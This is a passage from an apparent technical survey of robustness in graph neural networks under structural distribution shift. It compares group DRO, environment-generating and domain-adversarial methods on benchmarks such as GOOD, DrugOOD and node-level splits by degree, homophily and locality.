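Even this partial gain is missing from the GOOD results. One possible reason is that the node-level experiments use a GCN, in which node degrees fix the weights on the neighbours, so group DRO can change only how the network transforms the features. This can't be the whole explanation, because group DRO also gave no gain on the degree splits of GOOD-Cora in later experiments with graph attention networks, which learn their neighbour weights.

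In the concept splits, the problem is how the benchmark forms the groups. In the base-graph split of GOOD-Motif, each motif occurs mostly with one base graph, in 99%, 97% and 95% of cases in the three training environments. Any mixture of these environments therefore has a correlation between 95% and 99%, while the test data have none. Defining a group for each combination of motif and base graph, similar to the groups in Waterbirds, would solve this, because a balanced mixture of all nine combinations has no correlation and the uncertainty set would then include the test distribution. The six rare combinations would have only about 60 training graphs each, but the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, and group DRO worked well on that dataset with strong regularisation.

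Gui and colleagues did not use that regularisation in GOOD. They trained the models to convergence without a weight penalty and tuned only group DRO's step size, although they used dropout and kept the model with the best validation score. In sample runs, ERM's training score was above 99% on several of the HIV and sentiment-analysis splits, so group DRO had little training loss left to reweight. On the degree splits, however, training accuracy was only about 77% to 86%, so perfect fitting can't explain the lack of gains there. The more likely cause is the mismatch between the training groups and the test data.

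The VREx results are a partial test of this explanation. Gui and colleagues describe group DRO as interpolating between environment losses and VREx as extrapolating beyond them. On the covariate base-graph split of GOOD-Motif, VREx reached 71.47% against 68.66% for ERM, but the standard deviations were around three points. On the covariate degree splits, it scored 58.99% on GOOD-Arxiv and 56.30% on GOOD-Cora, almost the same as ERM. Extrapolating from differences between the training groups evidently doesn't help much if those differences are a poor guide to the test data.

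Mixup did better on GOOD-Cora's covariate degree split, scoring 58.20%. But it used a modified GCN and scored two points higher than ERM on unshifted data, so little of the gain may come from robustness to shift.

### Molecules with thousands of scaffolds

Groups can be very small in molecular data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with natural shift, includes more than 400,000 molecules with 128 kinds of label, and tests models on scaffolds absent from the training data. Group DRO reached average precision of 23.1% on the validation scaffolds and 22.4% on the test scaffolds.

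The training set has 44,930 scaffold groups with an average of 7.8 molecules each. Only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a typical group has about 0.1 positive examples of any one label. The group with the highest loss may simply contain one unusual molecule or one faulty measurement. GOOD uses the same source data but merges similar scaffolds into larger environments. There, group DRO scored 16.98% on new scaffolds and ERM scored 16.89%, so larger groups did not produce a meaningful gain either. (The two benchmarks split the data differently, so their scores are not comparable.)

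*DrugOOD* (2022), a drug discovery benchmark, raises the same concern. It tests whether models can predict how strongly molecules bind to a target when the scaffold, size or assay (the laboratory test that produced the measurement) changes. The paper notes that most methods for shifted data assume that each group has a decent number of examples, which is uncommon in drug development. These methods also made the training data harder to fit. On unshifted validation data from the scaffold split, ERM scored 94.84%, while Deep Coral scored 81.6% and IRM, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label, scored 77.66%. As in GOOD, the baseline model was trained without a weight penalty.

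### Group DRO in a 2026 comparison

Group DRO is still a baseline for new methods. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, compared it with ERM using a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), on data with shifts in features, time, language, degree and other properties. Group DRO scored higher than ERM in 18 of 34 comparisons and lower in 16.

On the covariate degree split of GOOD-Cora, group DRO scored 55.64% with the GCN and 55.03% with the GAT, slightly below ERM's 55.78% and 55.30%. On the concept split, it scored 0.35 points above ERM with the GCN and 0.05 points below with the GAT. The choice of network had much larger effects on some data sets. On a graph of university web pages, where the test pages came from new universities, replacing the GCN with a GAT raised ERM's accuracy from 16.1% to 31.5%.

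Their own method, CGRL, reached 59.68% and 60.05% on the covariate degree split. It draws the representations of nodes in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, and it doesn't need predefined groups. This suggests that changing the representation can help where reweighting the loss does not, although CGRL still scores more than ten points below the unshifted results in GOOD. The comparison may not treat all baselines equally, because the DANN scores on both degree splits are identical to those from 2022, including the standard deviations, and so probably don't come from new runs.

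### CMO: a constraint on feature means

Zhou (2025), in *Robust OOD Graph Learning via Mean Constraints and Noise Reduction*, changes how group DRO searches for the worst case. The groups are classes rather than ranges of a structural property. Zhou reasons that a classifier makes most of its mistakes between similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes, so the search should favour classes whose average features are close together.

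Constrained mean optimisation (CMO) expresses this as a limit on

$$\Delta(Q) = \sum_{i<j} \big\lVert\mu(Q_i) - \mu(Q_j)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu(Q_i)$ is the average feature vector of class $i$. A second limit keeps the reweighted distribution $Q$ close to the training distribution $P$. The weights then follow the gradient of

$$\sum_i q_i L_i - \lambda_1\big(D(Q\,\|\,P) - \rho_1\big) - \lambda_2\big(\Delta(Q) - \rho_2\big),$$

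where $D$ is a KL or chi-squared divergence, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the limits, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty stops a single class from taking all the weight. For the second to have any effect on the weights, the means must depend on $q$, and the paper does not define how they do.

A companion method, neighbour-aware noise reweighting (NNR), reduces the influence of training graphs that are probably mislabelled. For each training graph, it counts the neighbours that share its label and multiplies the graph's loss by the normalised count. Neighbours here are training graphs with similar features, not nodes joined by edges.

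Zhou first tested both methods on synthetic data with five classes of 3,000 examples and one of 300. When 15% of the labels were random, accuracy on the small class was 54.9% with ERM, 53.9% with group DRO and 67.8% with the KL version of CMO, while average accuracy was 80.9% in all three cases. NNR alone reached 70.1% on the small class. At 20% noise, CMO reached 62.8%, compared with 58.6% for NNR and 52.4% for group DRO.

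The results on part of DrugOOD are less favourable. The table gives accuracy on the rare class, then the common class, using the KL version of CMO.

| Split | ERM | Group DRO | CMO | CMO with NNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 13.0% / 96.2% | 14.3% / 95.3% | 19.3% / 90.6% | 21.2% / 89.7% |
| Scaffold | 6.3% / 97.6% | 8.9% / 96.3% | 8.5% / 96.1% | 15.2% / 92.6% |
| Size | 14.9% / 97.2% | 12.9% / 96.5% | 19.9% / 94.6% | 27.4% / 91.3% |

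Most of the improvement on the rare class is offset by lower accuracy on the common one. The assay test set has 305 molecules of the rare class and 4,338 of the common class. Compared with group DRO, CMO classified about 15 more rare-class molecules correctly and about 200 fewer common-class molecules. Relative to ERM, the average of the two class accuracies rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points with CMO, and by 0.9 to 3.3 points with CMO and NNR together. A developer might get much of the same trade-off by lowering the score at which an ordinary model predicts the rare class.

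Classes are sensible groups for these data because the class proportions also shift. The rare class makes up about 1% of the training molecules and more than 6% of the test molecules in all three splits. A mixture of the training classes can represent that change but not new scaffolds or molecules of unfamiliar sizes, so CMO has the same limit as other forms of group DRO when the structure changes.

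## Training against generated environments and domain classifiers

When no mixture of the training groups resembles the test data, an adversary can generate new environments during training by producing whole altered graphs. It must preserve the part of each graph that determines the labels, but a 2023 result shows that this part may not be identifiable from the training data alone. In domain-adversarial training, the adversary only predicts which domain a sample came from and does not alter the sample.

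### EERM: environments with unequal losses

VREx needs several environments whose losses it can compare, but node-level data often consist of one graph. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, supply the missing environments with $K$ generators, each of which edits the edges of the training graph. Their method, Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), trains the GNN to minimise

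$$\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1,\dots,L_K\big)+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on the graph from generator $k$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the average loss. The generators work against the GNN by maximising the variance. The node features and labels stay the same.

A linear example shows why the variance might help. Each node's label is the average of a first feature over its neighbourhood, plus noise. A second feature is a noisy copy of the labels, with extra noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that depends on the environment. Minimising the average loss gives the two features weights of

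$$\frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{2+\sigma^2},$$

or 2/3 and 1/3 if $\sigma^2=1$. The model thus relies on a feature that may be useless elsewhere. Penalising the variance pushes the second weight to zero, because only the second feature makes the loss differ between environments. Wu and colleagues state that minimising the variance alone gives the ideal weights, 1 and 0. But once the second weight is zero, the expected loss is the same in every environment for any first weight, so the model also needs the average loss to find the right one.

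Unlike the worst-case objective of the earlier methods, EERM's objective can favour a model that does worse on every graph. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on each of three graphs, and another has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$, EERM's objective is 0.10 for the first model and 0.12 for the second, so minimising it selects the first. A larger $\beta$ avoids this but brings the method closer to ordinary training on altered graphs.

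### Why the edits need a policy gradient

Each generator draws whole edge changes at random, so its output jumps from one graph to another and the loss has no gradient with respect to the drawn edges. The PGD attack of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing fractional edges. EERM keeps the edges whole and uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning. It relies on the identity

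$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_{A'\sim p_w}\big[R(A')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{A'\sim p_w}\big[R(A')\,\nabla_w\log p_w(A')\big],$$

where $p_w$ is the generator's distribution over graphs and $R$ is the reward. The right-hand side needs only the reward of each sampled graph and the gradient of its log-probability.

Suppose a generator flips a single edge with probability $p$, and the reward is 3 if it flips the edge and 1 if it doesn't. The expected reward is $1+2p$, so the true gradient is 2. At $p=0.5$, a single sample gives an estimate of either 6 or −2. These average to 2, but each is off by 4. EERM uses one reward for thousands of edge choices, and the published algorithm gives all $K$ generators the same reward, the variance, so each generator gets little information about which of its edits mattered.

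Each generator stores a score for every ordered pair of nodes. For each node, it turns the scores into probabilities and samples $s$ edge changes. This limits the edits much as a local budget does, but $s$ is the same for every node. A node with one neighbour can therefore have its whole neighbourhood replaced, which the degree-based budgets of Gosch and colleagues prevent.

### EERM on shifted data

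Wu and colleagues compared EERM with ERM on six data sets. Two, based on Cora and Amazon-Photo, have artificial shifts in the node features. The other four have natural shifts, which often involve the graph structure too. On a network of Bitcoin transactions, EERM improved the F1 score for detecting illicit transactions in later snapshots by about 10% on average. For GPRGNN models trained on arXiv papers from before 2011, it raised accuracy on 2018–2020 papers from 41.5% to 44.9%.

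The clearest structural shift was between the Facebook networks of different universities, which vary widely in size and density. EERM scored higher than ERM in eight of nine comparisons, but all accuracies on this two-class task were between 50% and 57%. The largest gain, from 50.2% to 53.8%, was smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

The GOOD benchmark gave less favourable results. The table covers four of its node-level data sets, with each score as a percentage.

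| Data set and property | Shift | ERM, unshifted test | EERM, unshifted test | ERM, shifted test | EERM, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebKB, university | covariate | 38.25 | 46.99 | 14.29 | 24.61 |
| WebKB, university | concept | 65.00 | 61.67 | 27.83 | 27.83 |
| Twitch, language | covariate | 70.66 | 73.87 | 48.95 | 51.34 |
| Twitch, language | concept | 80.29 | 83.91 | 57.32 | 51.94 |
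| CBAS, colour | covariate | 89.29 | 67.62 | 76.00 | 52.86 |
| CBAS, colour | concept | 89.79 | 78.33 | 82.36 | 64.29 |
| Cora, degree | covariate | 72.27 | 73.32 | 56.30 | 56.88 |
| Cora, degree | concept | 68.71 | 66.50 | 60.54 | 58.38 |

EERM's largest gain over ERM was on the covariate split of WebKB, a graph of university web pages. But it also scored almost nine points higher than ERM on unshifted data there, so most of the gain may not come from robustness to shift. The same is true of the covariate split of Twitch. On Cora's degree splits, the only ones in the table defined by structure, EERM scored 0.6 points higher than ERM on one and 2.2 points lower on the other. It also did worse than ERM on both Cora splits by word diversity.

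EERM probably does worse than ERM on CBAS because it edits edges. This synthetic graph has small house-shaped motifs attached to a larger base, and the task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base. Editing the edges can destroy the houses, but EERM keeps the original labels. The shift is in the nodes' colours, which the generators never change. EERM was more than 21 points behind ERM even on the unshifted test data of the covariate split, so it had failed to learn the basic task.

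EERM ran out of memory on GOOD's version of arXiv, which has 169,343 nodes. Each generator learns a score for every ordered pair of nodes, which amounts to 28.7 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE can learn to generate environments, but that this adversarial training is difficult and needs improvement.

*Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) uses graphs from EERM's generators as training domains for two baselines that need more than one domain. One of these baselines gives extra training to minority distributions, much as group DRO does. Generating the domains avoids the need for predefined groups, but makes the result depend on the generators.

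### Adversarial masks for covariate shift

In *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift*, Sui, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduce Adversarial Invariant Augmentation (AIA), a method for graph-level prediction that, unlike EERM, is designed to protect the parts of the graph that determine the label. They call these parts stable features and the rest environmental features. In a molecule, a functional group might be stable and the scaffold environmental.

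AIA starts from the Wasserstein objective with a fixed penalty, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues. The transport cost is the squared distance between the model's embeddings of the original and altered graphs. Instead of searching for a new perturbation of each graph, AIA trains a network to produce an adversarial mask, which multiplies each node's features and each edge's weight by a number between 0 and 1. A second network produces a mask $M_{\text{sta}}$ that marks the stable features. The combined mask is

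$$\widetilde M=(1-M_{\text{sta}})\odot M_{\text{adv}}+M_{\text{sta}}.$$

If the adversary gives an edge a weight of 0.2, the combined weight is 0.92 when the edge's stable value is 0.9, but only 0.28 when the stable value is 0.1. The altered graph therefore keeps most of the edges to which the second network assigns high stable values.

This changes the original objective in two ways. The adversary maximises the loss before the protection applies, so it may learn to remove stable features that the second mask then restores. The classifier trains on the protected graph, which is no longer the worst case in the Wasserstein objective. The masks also can't add nodes or edges, so they can't turn a small training graph into a larger one.

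The table compares AIA with two other kinds of augmentation on the splits by base graph and by size. DropEdge deletes random edges, and FLAG perturbs node features. Scores are percentages.

| Data set and shift | ERM | DropEdge | FLAG | AIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base graph | 68.66 | 45.08 | 61.12 | 73.64 |
| Motif, size | 51.74 | 45.63 | 51.66 | 55.85 |
| Molhiv, size | 59.94 | 58.53 | 60.59 | 61.64 |
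| Molbbbp, size | 78.29 | 78.32 | 79.26 | 81.03 |

AIA scored higher than 16 other methods in all seven of the paper's main tests. Each of its gains over ERM is smaller than AIA's standard deviation between runs, so their consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain. The ERM scores for Motif and Molhiv are identical to those in GOOD and probably come from that benchmark, so AIA and ERM may not have had the same tuning.

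Sui and colleagues also measured the distance between the augmented graphs and the test graphs, from 0 (full overlap) to 1 (no overlap). On the size split of Motif, the distance was 0.522 for the original training graphs, 0.161 after DropEdge and 0.098 after AIA. DropEdge lowered accuracy by six points even though it brought the training graphs much closer to the test graphs. It deletes edges at random, which can break the motif that determines the label. Similarity to the test graphs doesn't help if the augmentation damages this stable part.

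When Sui and colleagues replaced the adversarial masks with random ones, the method still beat ERM but did worse than full AIA. The adversary therefore contributes to the gain, but some of it comes from protecting the stable part of the graph while varying the rest at random. The best share of the graph to treat as stable ranged from 0.1–0.3 on Molhiv to 0.3–0.8 on Motif and Molbbbp, so developers have to tune it for each data set.

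*Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) also trains an adversary to raise the loss. It adds one term that keeps the representations semantically consistent, to preserve the labels, and another that prevents degenerate environments.

### AdvSynGNN and the worst case for each sample

*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph generator with a discriminator, a second network that penalises unrealistic changes to the graph. For each pair of nodes, the generator outputs a probability of flipping the edge between them. The model trains on the resulting fractional edges, as in the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues, so the generator can be trained with ordinary gradients, without REINFORCE.

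Fu and colleagues describe their objective as distributional robustness, but the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A+\Delta;x),y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the average, so each sample gets its own worst-case perturbation $\Delta$ of the adjacency matrix $\tilde A$. This makes the method adversarial training rather than DRO, where the samples share one limit on the total change.

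On a single graph, this objective is even stricter than an ordinary edge attack. Suppose the loss is averaged over two nodes and an attacker may change one edge. One possible change raises only the first node's loss, by 1, and another raises only the second's, also by 1. An attack on the shared graph can make only one of these changes, so it raises the average loss by 0.5. Taking the worst case separately for each node raises the average by 1, although no single graph within the budget produces that large an increase.

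In each round, the published algorithm updates the discriminator and the generator, builds one perturbed graph and trains the model on it, without computing this maximum. Fu and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus a term for the model's sensitivity to edge changes. They conclude that minimising the worst-case loss controls this sensitivity, but an upper bound on the worst-case loss doesn't imply that.

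AdvSynGNN reached 75.5% accuracy on arXiv, compared with 71.7% for a GCN. Removing the generator and discriminator lowered AdvSynGNN's accuracy to 73.7%. On a protein graph, randomly deleting 5% of the edges and adding the same number lowered its score by 2.05%, compared with 7.95% for the GCN. This is a mild test because the edge changes were random.

The evidence about what the generator learned is also weak. Fu and colleagues report that the generator disproportionately targets high-degree nodes, because 73% of the edges it changed on the protein graph had at least one endpoint above the median degree. But about 75% of randomly chosen node pairs would meet the same criterion.

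### Why generated environments need further assumptions

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a method can find the invariant part of a graph without knowing the true environments. Each graph is made of an invariant piece, which fails to match the label with the same probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and a spurious piece, which fails to match it with a probability $\beta_e$ that varies between environments.

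Generating new environments can make the problem worse by reinforcing a model's mistake about which part of a graph is invariant. Some methods split each graph into an estimated invariant piece and an estimated spurious piece, then combine pieces from different graphs and keep the label of the graph that supplied the estimated invariant piece. Suppose $\alpha=0.25$ and the two training environments have $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.2$. The spurious piece predicts the label better, so a model may mistake it for the invariant one. If it does, the real invariant piece in the generated data comes from a random graph and matches the label only half the time, while the spurious piece is still wrong in 15% of cases.

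Inferring environment labels from mixed data can also fail. If $\alpha=0.2$ and two environments of equal size have $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.3$, each piece is wrong in 20% of the mixed data. Swapping the roles of the two pieces gives the same data, so an algorithm that chooses the right piece in one case must choose the wrong piece in the other, however many graphs it sees.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that exclude these cases:

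- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious piece, at least two training environments differ in its relation to the label, while the invariant piece's relation stays the same.
- Variation consistency: the same piece, invariant or spurious, has the stronger relation to the label in every training environment.

The formal version of the second assumption requires only that the strengths differ within each environment. The example with $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.3$ satisfies this but is still unsolvable, so the method needs the stronger version that Chen and colleagues explain in words.

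They state that the problem extends to adversarial augmentation and cite EERM as an example, although they did not test it. EERM's theory assumes that part of each neighbourhood has a stable relation to the label and that the rest varies arbitrarily between environments. The stable part can't be identified from a single training graph, and editing edges while keeping labels fixed doesn't add the missing information. AIA faces a similar risk, because its second network also has to identify the stable features from the training data. *GraphMETRO* (2023) raises the related practical objection that methods that infer possible shifts from training data depend largely on how they construct the environments, and that the number of possible environments grows combinatorially.

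Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, trains an assistant model by ERM instead of generating graphs. It splits the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. The assistant tends to learn the strongest relation in the data, so the strength of the spurious relation should differ between the two sets. GALA then looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label have most in common across the sets.

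GALA reached 72.5% accuracy on synthetic three-class graphs where the invariant piece matched the label 70% of the time and the spurious piece matched it 90% of the time. ERM reached 42.7%, and GREA, a method that recombines pieces, reached 39.0%. GALA's gains over ERM were much smaller under natural structural shift, at 2.6 and 0.8 points on two DrugOOD splits by molecule size and 2.1 points on sentence graphs whose average degree was lower in the test data.

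### Hiding the domain from a classifier

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use domain labels that already exist. An encoder $h$ turns each input into a representation, a classifier $c$ predicts the label from it, and a second classifier $d$ guesses the domain. Training solves

$$\min_{h,c}\ \max_d\ \Big\{L_{\text{label}}(c,h)-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}(d,h)\Big\}.$$

The domain classifier is trained to predict the domain from the encoder's representations, while the encoder is trained to make those representations useful for predicting the label but uninformative about the domain. DAGNN (domain-adversarial graph neural network) applies the same idea with a GNN as the encoder.

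DANN maximises over the parameters of the domain classifier, not over graphs or distributions. It doesn't search for inputs with a higher loss, so its objective has no uncertainty set and doesn't bound the loss on a perturbed graph. *Graphs Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes DANN as learning features that are similar in the training and test domains. This requires unlabelled data from the test domain. If only the training domains are available, DANN can make features similar across them, but the features may still differ in a new domain.

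Hiding the domain can also remove information about the label. Suppose two domains are equally large, and a class makes up 80% of the nodes in one and 20% in the other. If the predictions are independent of the domain, the model must predict the class equally often in both, so at least 30% of its predictions across the two domains are wrong.

Homophily shift causes the opposite problem. In the two-class model of Bao and colleagues, suppose the classes are equally common and the encoder outputs only the average of a node's neighbours. When homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the two classes swap their distributions of averages, but the overall distribution stays the same. The domain classifier can't distinguish the graphs, so the encoder completely hides the domain. Yet a label classifier trained on the first graph will misclassify most nodes in the second.

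In GOOD, which uses the training environments as DANN's domains, DANN had the best score on 4 of the 34 shifted splits. It scored within 0.3 points of ERM on seven of the ten splits by degree, size and base graph in the earlier group DRO table. On the other three, it scored 3.2 points below ERM on Motif's covariate base-graph split, 1.3 below on HIV's covariate size split and 2.0 above on HIV's concept size split. Its largest gain under a size-related shift was on a sentiment data set split by sentence length, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.0% on the concept split. On the covariate split, DANN scored 1.6 points below ERM.

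## Whether robustness to attack carries over to natural structural shift

Researchers have tested adversarial training against edge attacks almost entirely on attacked graphs. No published experiment appears to train a node classifier this way and then test it on a natural structural split. Theory and related experiments suggest that some of the robustness should carry over, mainly when the shift makes neighbours less informative. But they also suggest that adversarial training often does not address the cause of the lost accuracy, which is that the new graph requires a different way of combining a node's information with that of its neighbours.

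### The argument for transfer

Adversarial training teaches a model to depend less on any single edge, which should help whether an attacker or a natural shift made the edge misleading. Attacks also tend to lower homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, as one common natural shift does. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that for a two-layer GNN without non-linear functions, an edge change on a homophilic graph can raise the loss at a target node only if it lowers homophily. The attacker has to delete a link to a node with the same label or add a link to a node with a different one.

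Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, measured this effect on Cora. They used Metattack, which alters the graph before training, with a budget of 20% of the edges. The attack created a homophily shift, leaving homophily at 0.42 in the training graph and 0.70 in the test graph. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a study of GNNs that count small patterns such as triangles, found that attacked graphs also differed from clean ones in their average pattern counts. The difference was statistically significant for almost all patterns at budgets of 10% or more.

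The two-class formula of Bao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much robustness could carry over. It sets the best weight on the neighbours' average to the number of neighbours that share the node's label minus the number that don't. For a node with ten neighbours and homophily 0.8, that is 8 − 2 = 6. An attacker with a local budget of five can lower the difference by one with each change, which brings the best weight down to 1. If every node faces such an attack, training for the worst case selects that weight.

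In the first section's table, a weight of 1 also does better than a weight of 6 when homophily falls to 0.2 or the degree falls to 2. An attack within the budget leaves a ten-neighbour node with at least five neighbours, so the fall to degree 2 is outside the uncertainty set, and training can still help against it.

The benefit depends on the direction of the shift. If homophily rises from 0.8 to 1, a weight of 6 gives 99.9% accuracy and a weight of 1 gives 97%. On heterophilic graphs, attacks can also change homophily in either direction. With five classes, Zhu and colleagues' theorem implies that an effective attack on a node with up to three neighbours always lowers homophily. But if the target has ten neighbours and the node at the other end of the changed edge has at least seven, the effective changes can be those that raise homophily, provided homophily is initially low enough.

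The effects of natural shifts can be just as inconsistent. *GraphUniverse* (2025) tested models on synthetic graphs after changing homophily by 0.1, average degree by 4 or graph size by 200 nodes. Raising homophily could harm a model's performance if the graphs started with low homophily, but improve it if they started with medium homophily.

### Degree shift and the attack budget

Natural shifts are often much larger than the attacks used in training. For example, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark*, split Cora by degree, training on the half of the nodes with the highest degrees and testing on the quarter with the lowest. The mean degree was 5.94 in training and 1.28 in testing.

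Gosch and colleagues set the local budget at half a node's degree, so an attacker can delete at most three edges from a node with six. That leaves three neighbours, still more than twice the test average of 1.28. The global budget is also too small. Lowering the average degree of the training nodes to 1.28 would take at least 3,150 deletions, about 60% of Cora's 5,278 edges, even if every deleted edge joined two training nodes. Gosch and colleagues mostly trained with budgets of up to 20%.

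This comparison is only an illustration, because the two sides of the split contain different nodes and no node lost any edges. Papers with few links may also differ from well-connected ones in their words or topics, and changing the edges would not reproduce those differences.

### When a link stops indicating the same label

There is a more basic limit under homophily shift, because local budgets rule out large changes in what a node's neighbours indicate about its label. Suppose an attacker may change up to half as many edges as a node has neighbours. If more than 75% of the neighbours share the node's label, most of them still will after any such attack. With eight out of ten, the worst the attacker can do is add five neighbours with other labels, which leaves eight out of fifteen, or 53%. A natural fall in homophily to 0.2 is far outside the changes this attacker can make.

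Dropping the local budgets would bring such neighbourhoods into the set, but training would then push the model to ignore the edges. The model still couldn't learn the negative weight that suits homophily 0.2, because that weight would misclassify most nodes in the training graph.

Real graphs contain a milder version of this problem even without a shift. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that homophilic graphs contain some heterophilic nodes and heterophilic graphs some homophilic ones. GNNs do well on nodes that follow their graph's majority pattern and worse on the rest. On PubMed and arXiv, networks that ignore the edges beat a GCN on nodes with homophily below 0.4, while the GCN did better on homophilic nodes.

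The cause is the same as under homophily shift. With two classes, the neighbours of a class-1 node with homophily 0.2 look on average like those of a class-2 node with homophily 0.8, so a classifier trained mostly on nodes like the class-2 node will put the class-1 node in class 2.

Mao and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the loss for a group of test nodes. For a simplified GNN, the bound grows with

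$$\epsilon_m+\rho\,\lvert h_{\text{tr}}-h_m\rvert,$$

where $h_{\text{tr}}$ and $h_m$ are the homophily of the training nodes and the test group, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class centres. The term $\epsilon_m$ measures how far the test nodes' averaged features are from those of the nearest training nodes. Adversarial training doesn't change the difference in homophily. It can only make the model less sensitive to it.

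To test the effect directly, they trained models on majority nodes and evaluated them on minority nodes. The first row of the table gives a GCN's accuracy on a random split of the same size, and the other rows use the majority-minority split. GCNII is a deeper GNN.

| Model | PubMed | arXiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random split | 89.2% | 73.0% | 58.1% | 75.1% |
| GCN | 51.0% | 34.9% | 32.1% | 43.4% |
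| Network that ignores edges | 68.4% | 33.2% | 24.6% | 34.8% |
| GPRGNN | 57.2% | 35.0% | 42.4% | 35.3% |
| GCNII | 67.8% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 41.3% |
| EERM with a GCN | 65.4% | 34.2% | 40.9% | 45.8% |
| EERM with GCNII | 67.6% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 48.6% |

EERM is the closest method in the table to adversarial training on edges, because its generators edit the graph adversarially. It raised the GCN's accuracy by 14 points on PubMed, but the GCN still scored three points below a network that ignores the edges. It slightly lowered the GCN's accuracy on arXiv. EERM performed better with GCNII than with a GCN on all four graphs.

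Mao and colleagues argue that methods such as EERM struggle here because they look for one relation between neighbourhood and label that holds everywhere, while homophilic and heterophilic nodes follow different relations. They also found that homophily differed by an average of 0.36 between the training and test networks in the Facebook data used to evaluate EERM. On those data, methods designed for shift gained only 0.12% on average.

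### Splits by popularity, locality and density

Bazhenov and colleagues designed splits that work on any graph and cover other kinds of structural shift. They sort the nodes by one structural property, then randomly divide the first half into training nodes (30% of the graph), validation nodes (10%) and unshifted test nodes (10%). In the second half, the nodes closest to the first half form a shifted validation set (10%), and the remaining, most extreme nodes form the shifted test set (40%).

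- Popularity: The property is PageRank, the share of time that a random walk spends at each node if it sometimes jumps to a random node. Training uses the most popular nodes.
- Locality: The walk always jumps back to the single most popular node. Training uses the nodes it visits most, which form a compact region around that node.
- Density: The property is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked. Training uses nodes in tightly knit neighbourhoods. The shifted nodes include both high-degree hubs and nodes with a single neighbour.

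The average relative drop in ERM's accuracy on the shifted nodes was 4.4% for popularity, 13.6% for locality and 5.5% for density. The largest drop was 30.9%, on the locality split of a network of photography products that customers bought together.

The comparison of training methods included EERM, DANN, Deep Coral and two simpler methods, Mixup and a deep ensemble, which combines several ordinary models trained from different random starting points. It did not include adversarial training on edges or any form of DRO, though in the GOOD benchmark group DRO scored about the same as ERM on degree splits. The table gives each method's average rank on the shifted nodes of seven graphs, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

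| Method | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Mixup | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| EERM | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| DANN | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Deep Coral | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Mixup and the ensemble, the two simpler methods, ranked best under all three shifts. On the locality split of Cora-ML, for example, accuracy was 78.4% with Mixup and 75.4% with the ensemble, compared with 72.1% for ERM, 70.0% for EERM and 65.0% for DANN. Mixup also ranked first on unshifted nodes, so part of its lead probably comes from producing better models in general. EERM ranked above ERM under locality shift but below it under density shift, so its adversarial edge changes brought no consistent benefit.

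Locality shift is also a poor match for edge attacks. An attack changes the links among existing nodes, while a new region has different nodes with different features. The locality splits also changed the class proportions the most. When Bazhenov and colleagues enlarged the in-distribution part from 50% to 70% and then 90% of the nodes, ERM's average performance drop under locality shift fell from 13.6% to 4.7% and then 1.0%. The test nodes differ between these settings, but the trend suggests that training on more regions of the graph would remove much of the drop.

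One change to the architecture helped in both settings. Bazhenov and colleagues replaced the first GCN layer with an ordinary neural-network layer, added connections that skip layers and switched to GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own representation separately from its neighbours'. On shifted nodes, the new design did better than the old one on five of seven graphs under popularity shift and five of seven under density shift, and worse on none. Under locality shift it did better on three and worse on two. On Cora-ML the gains were 0.1 to 2.0 points.

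Zhu and colleagues found that processing a node's own features separately from its neighbours' also helps against attacks. In their simplified GNN, putting more weight on the node's own features reduces the damage from each harmful edge change. In their experiments, GNNs with this separation were up to 11.1 times more certifiably robust than standard ones.

### A model that resists attack but fails when homophily reverses

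Lei and colleagues tested the same architectures under both attack and a natural-style shift, so their results are the clearest evidence that a model can be robust to one but not the other. They trained the models without adversarial training. After Metattack on Cora, GPRGNN scored 76.3%, a GCN scored 63.8%, and five specialised defences scored between 60.4% and 76.0%. Only Lei and colleagues' own model, EvenNet, did better than GPRGNN, at 77.7%.

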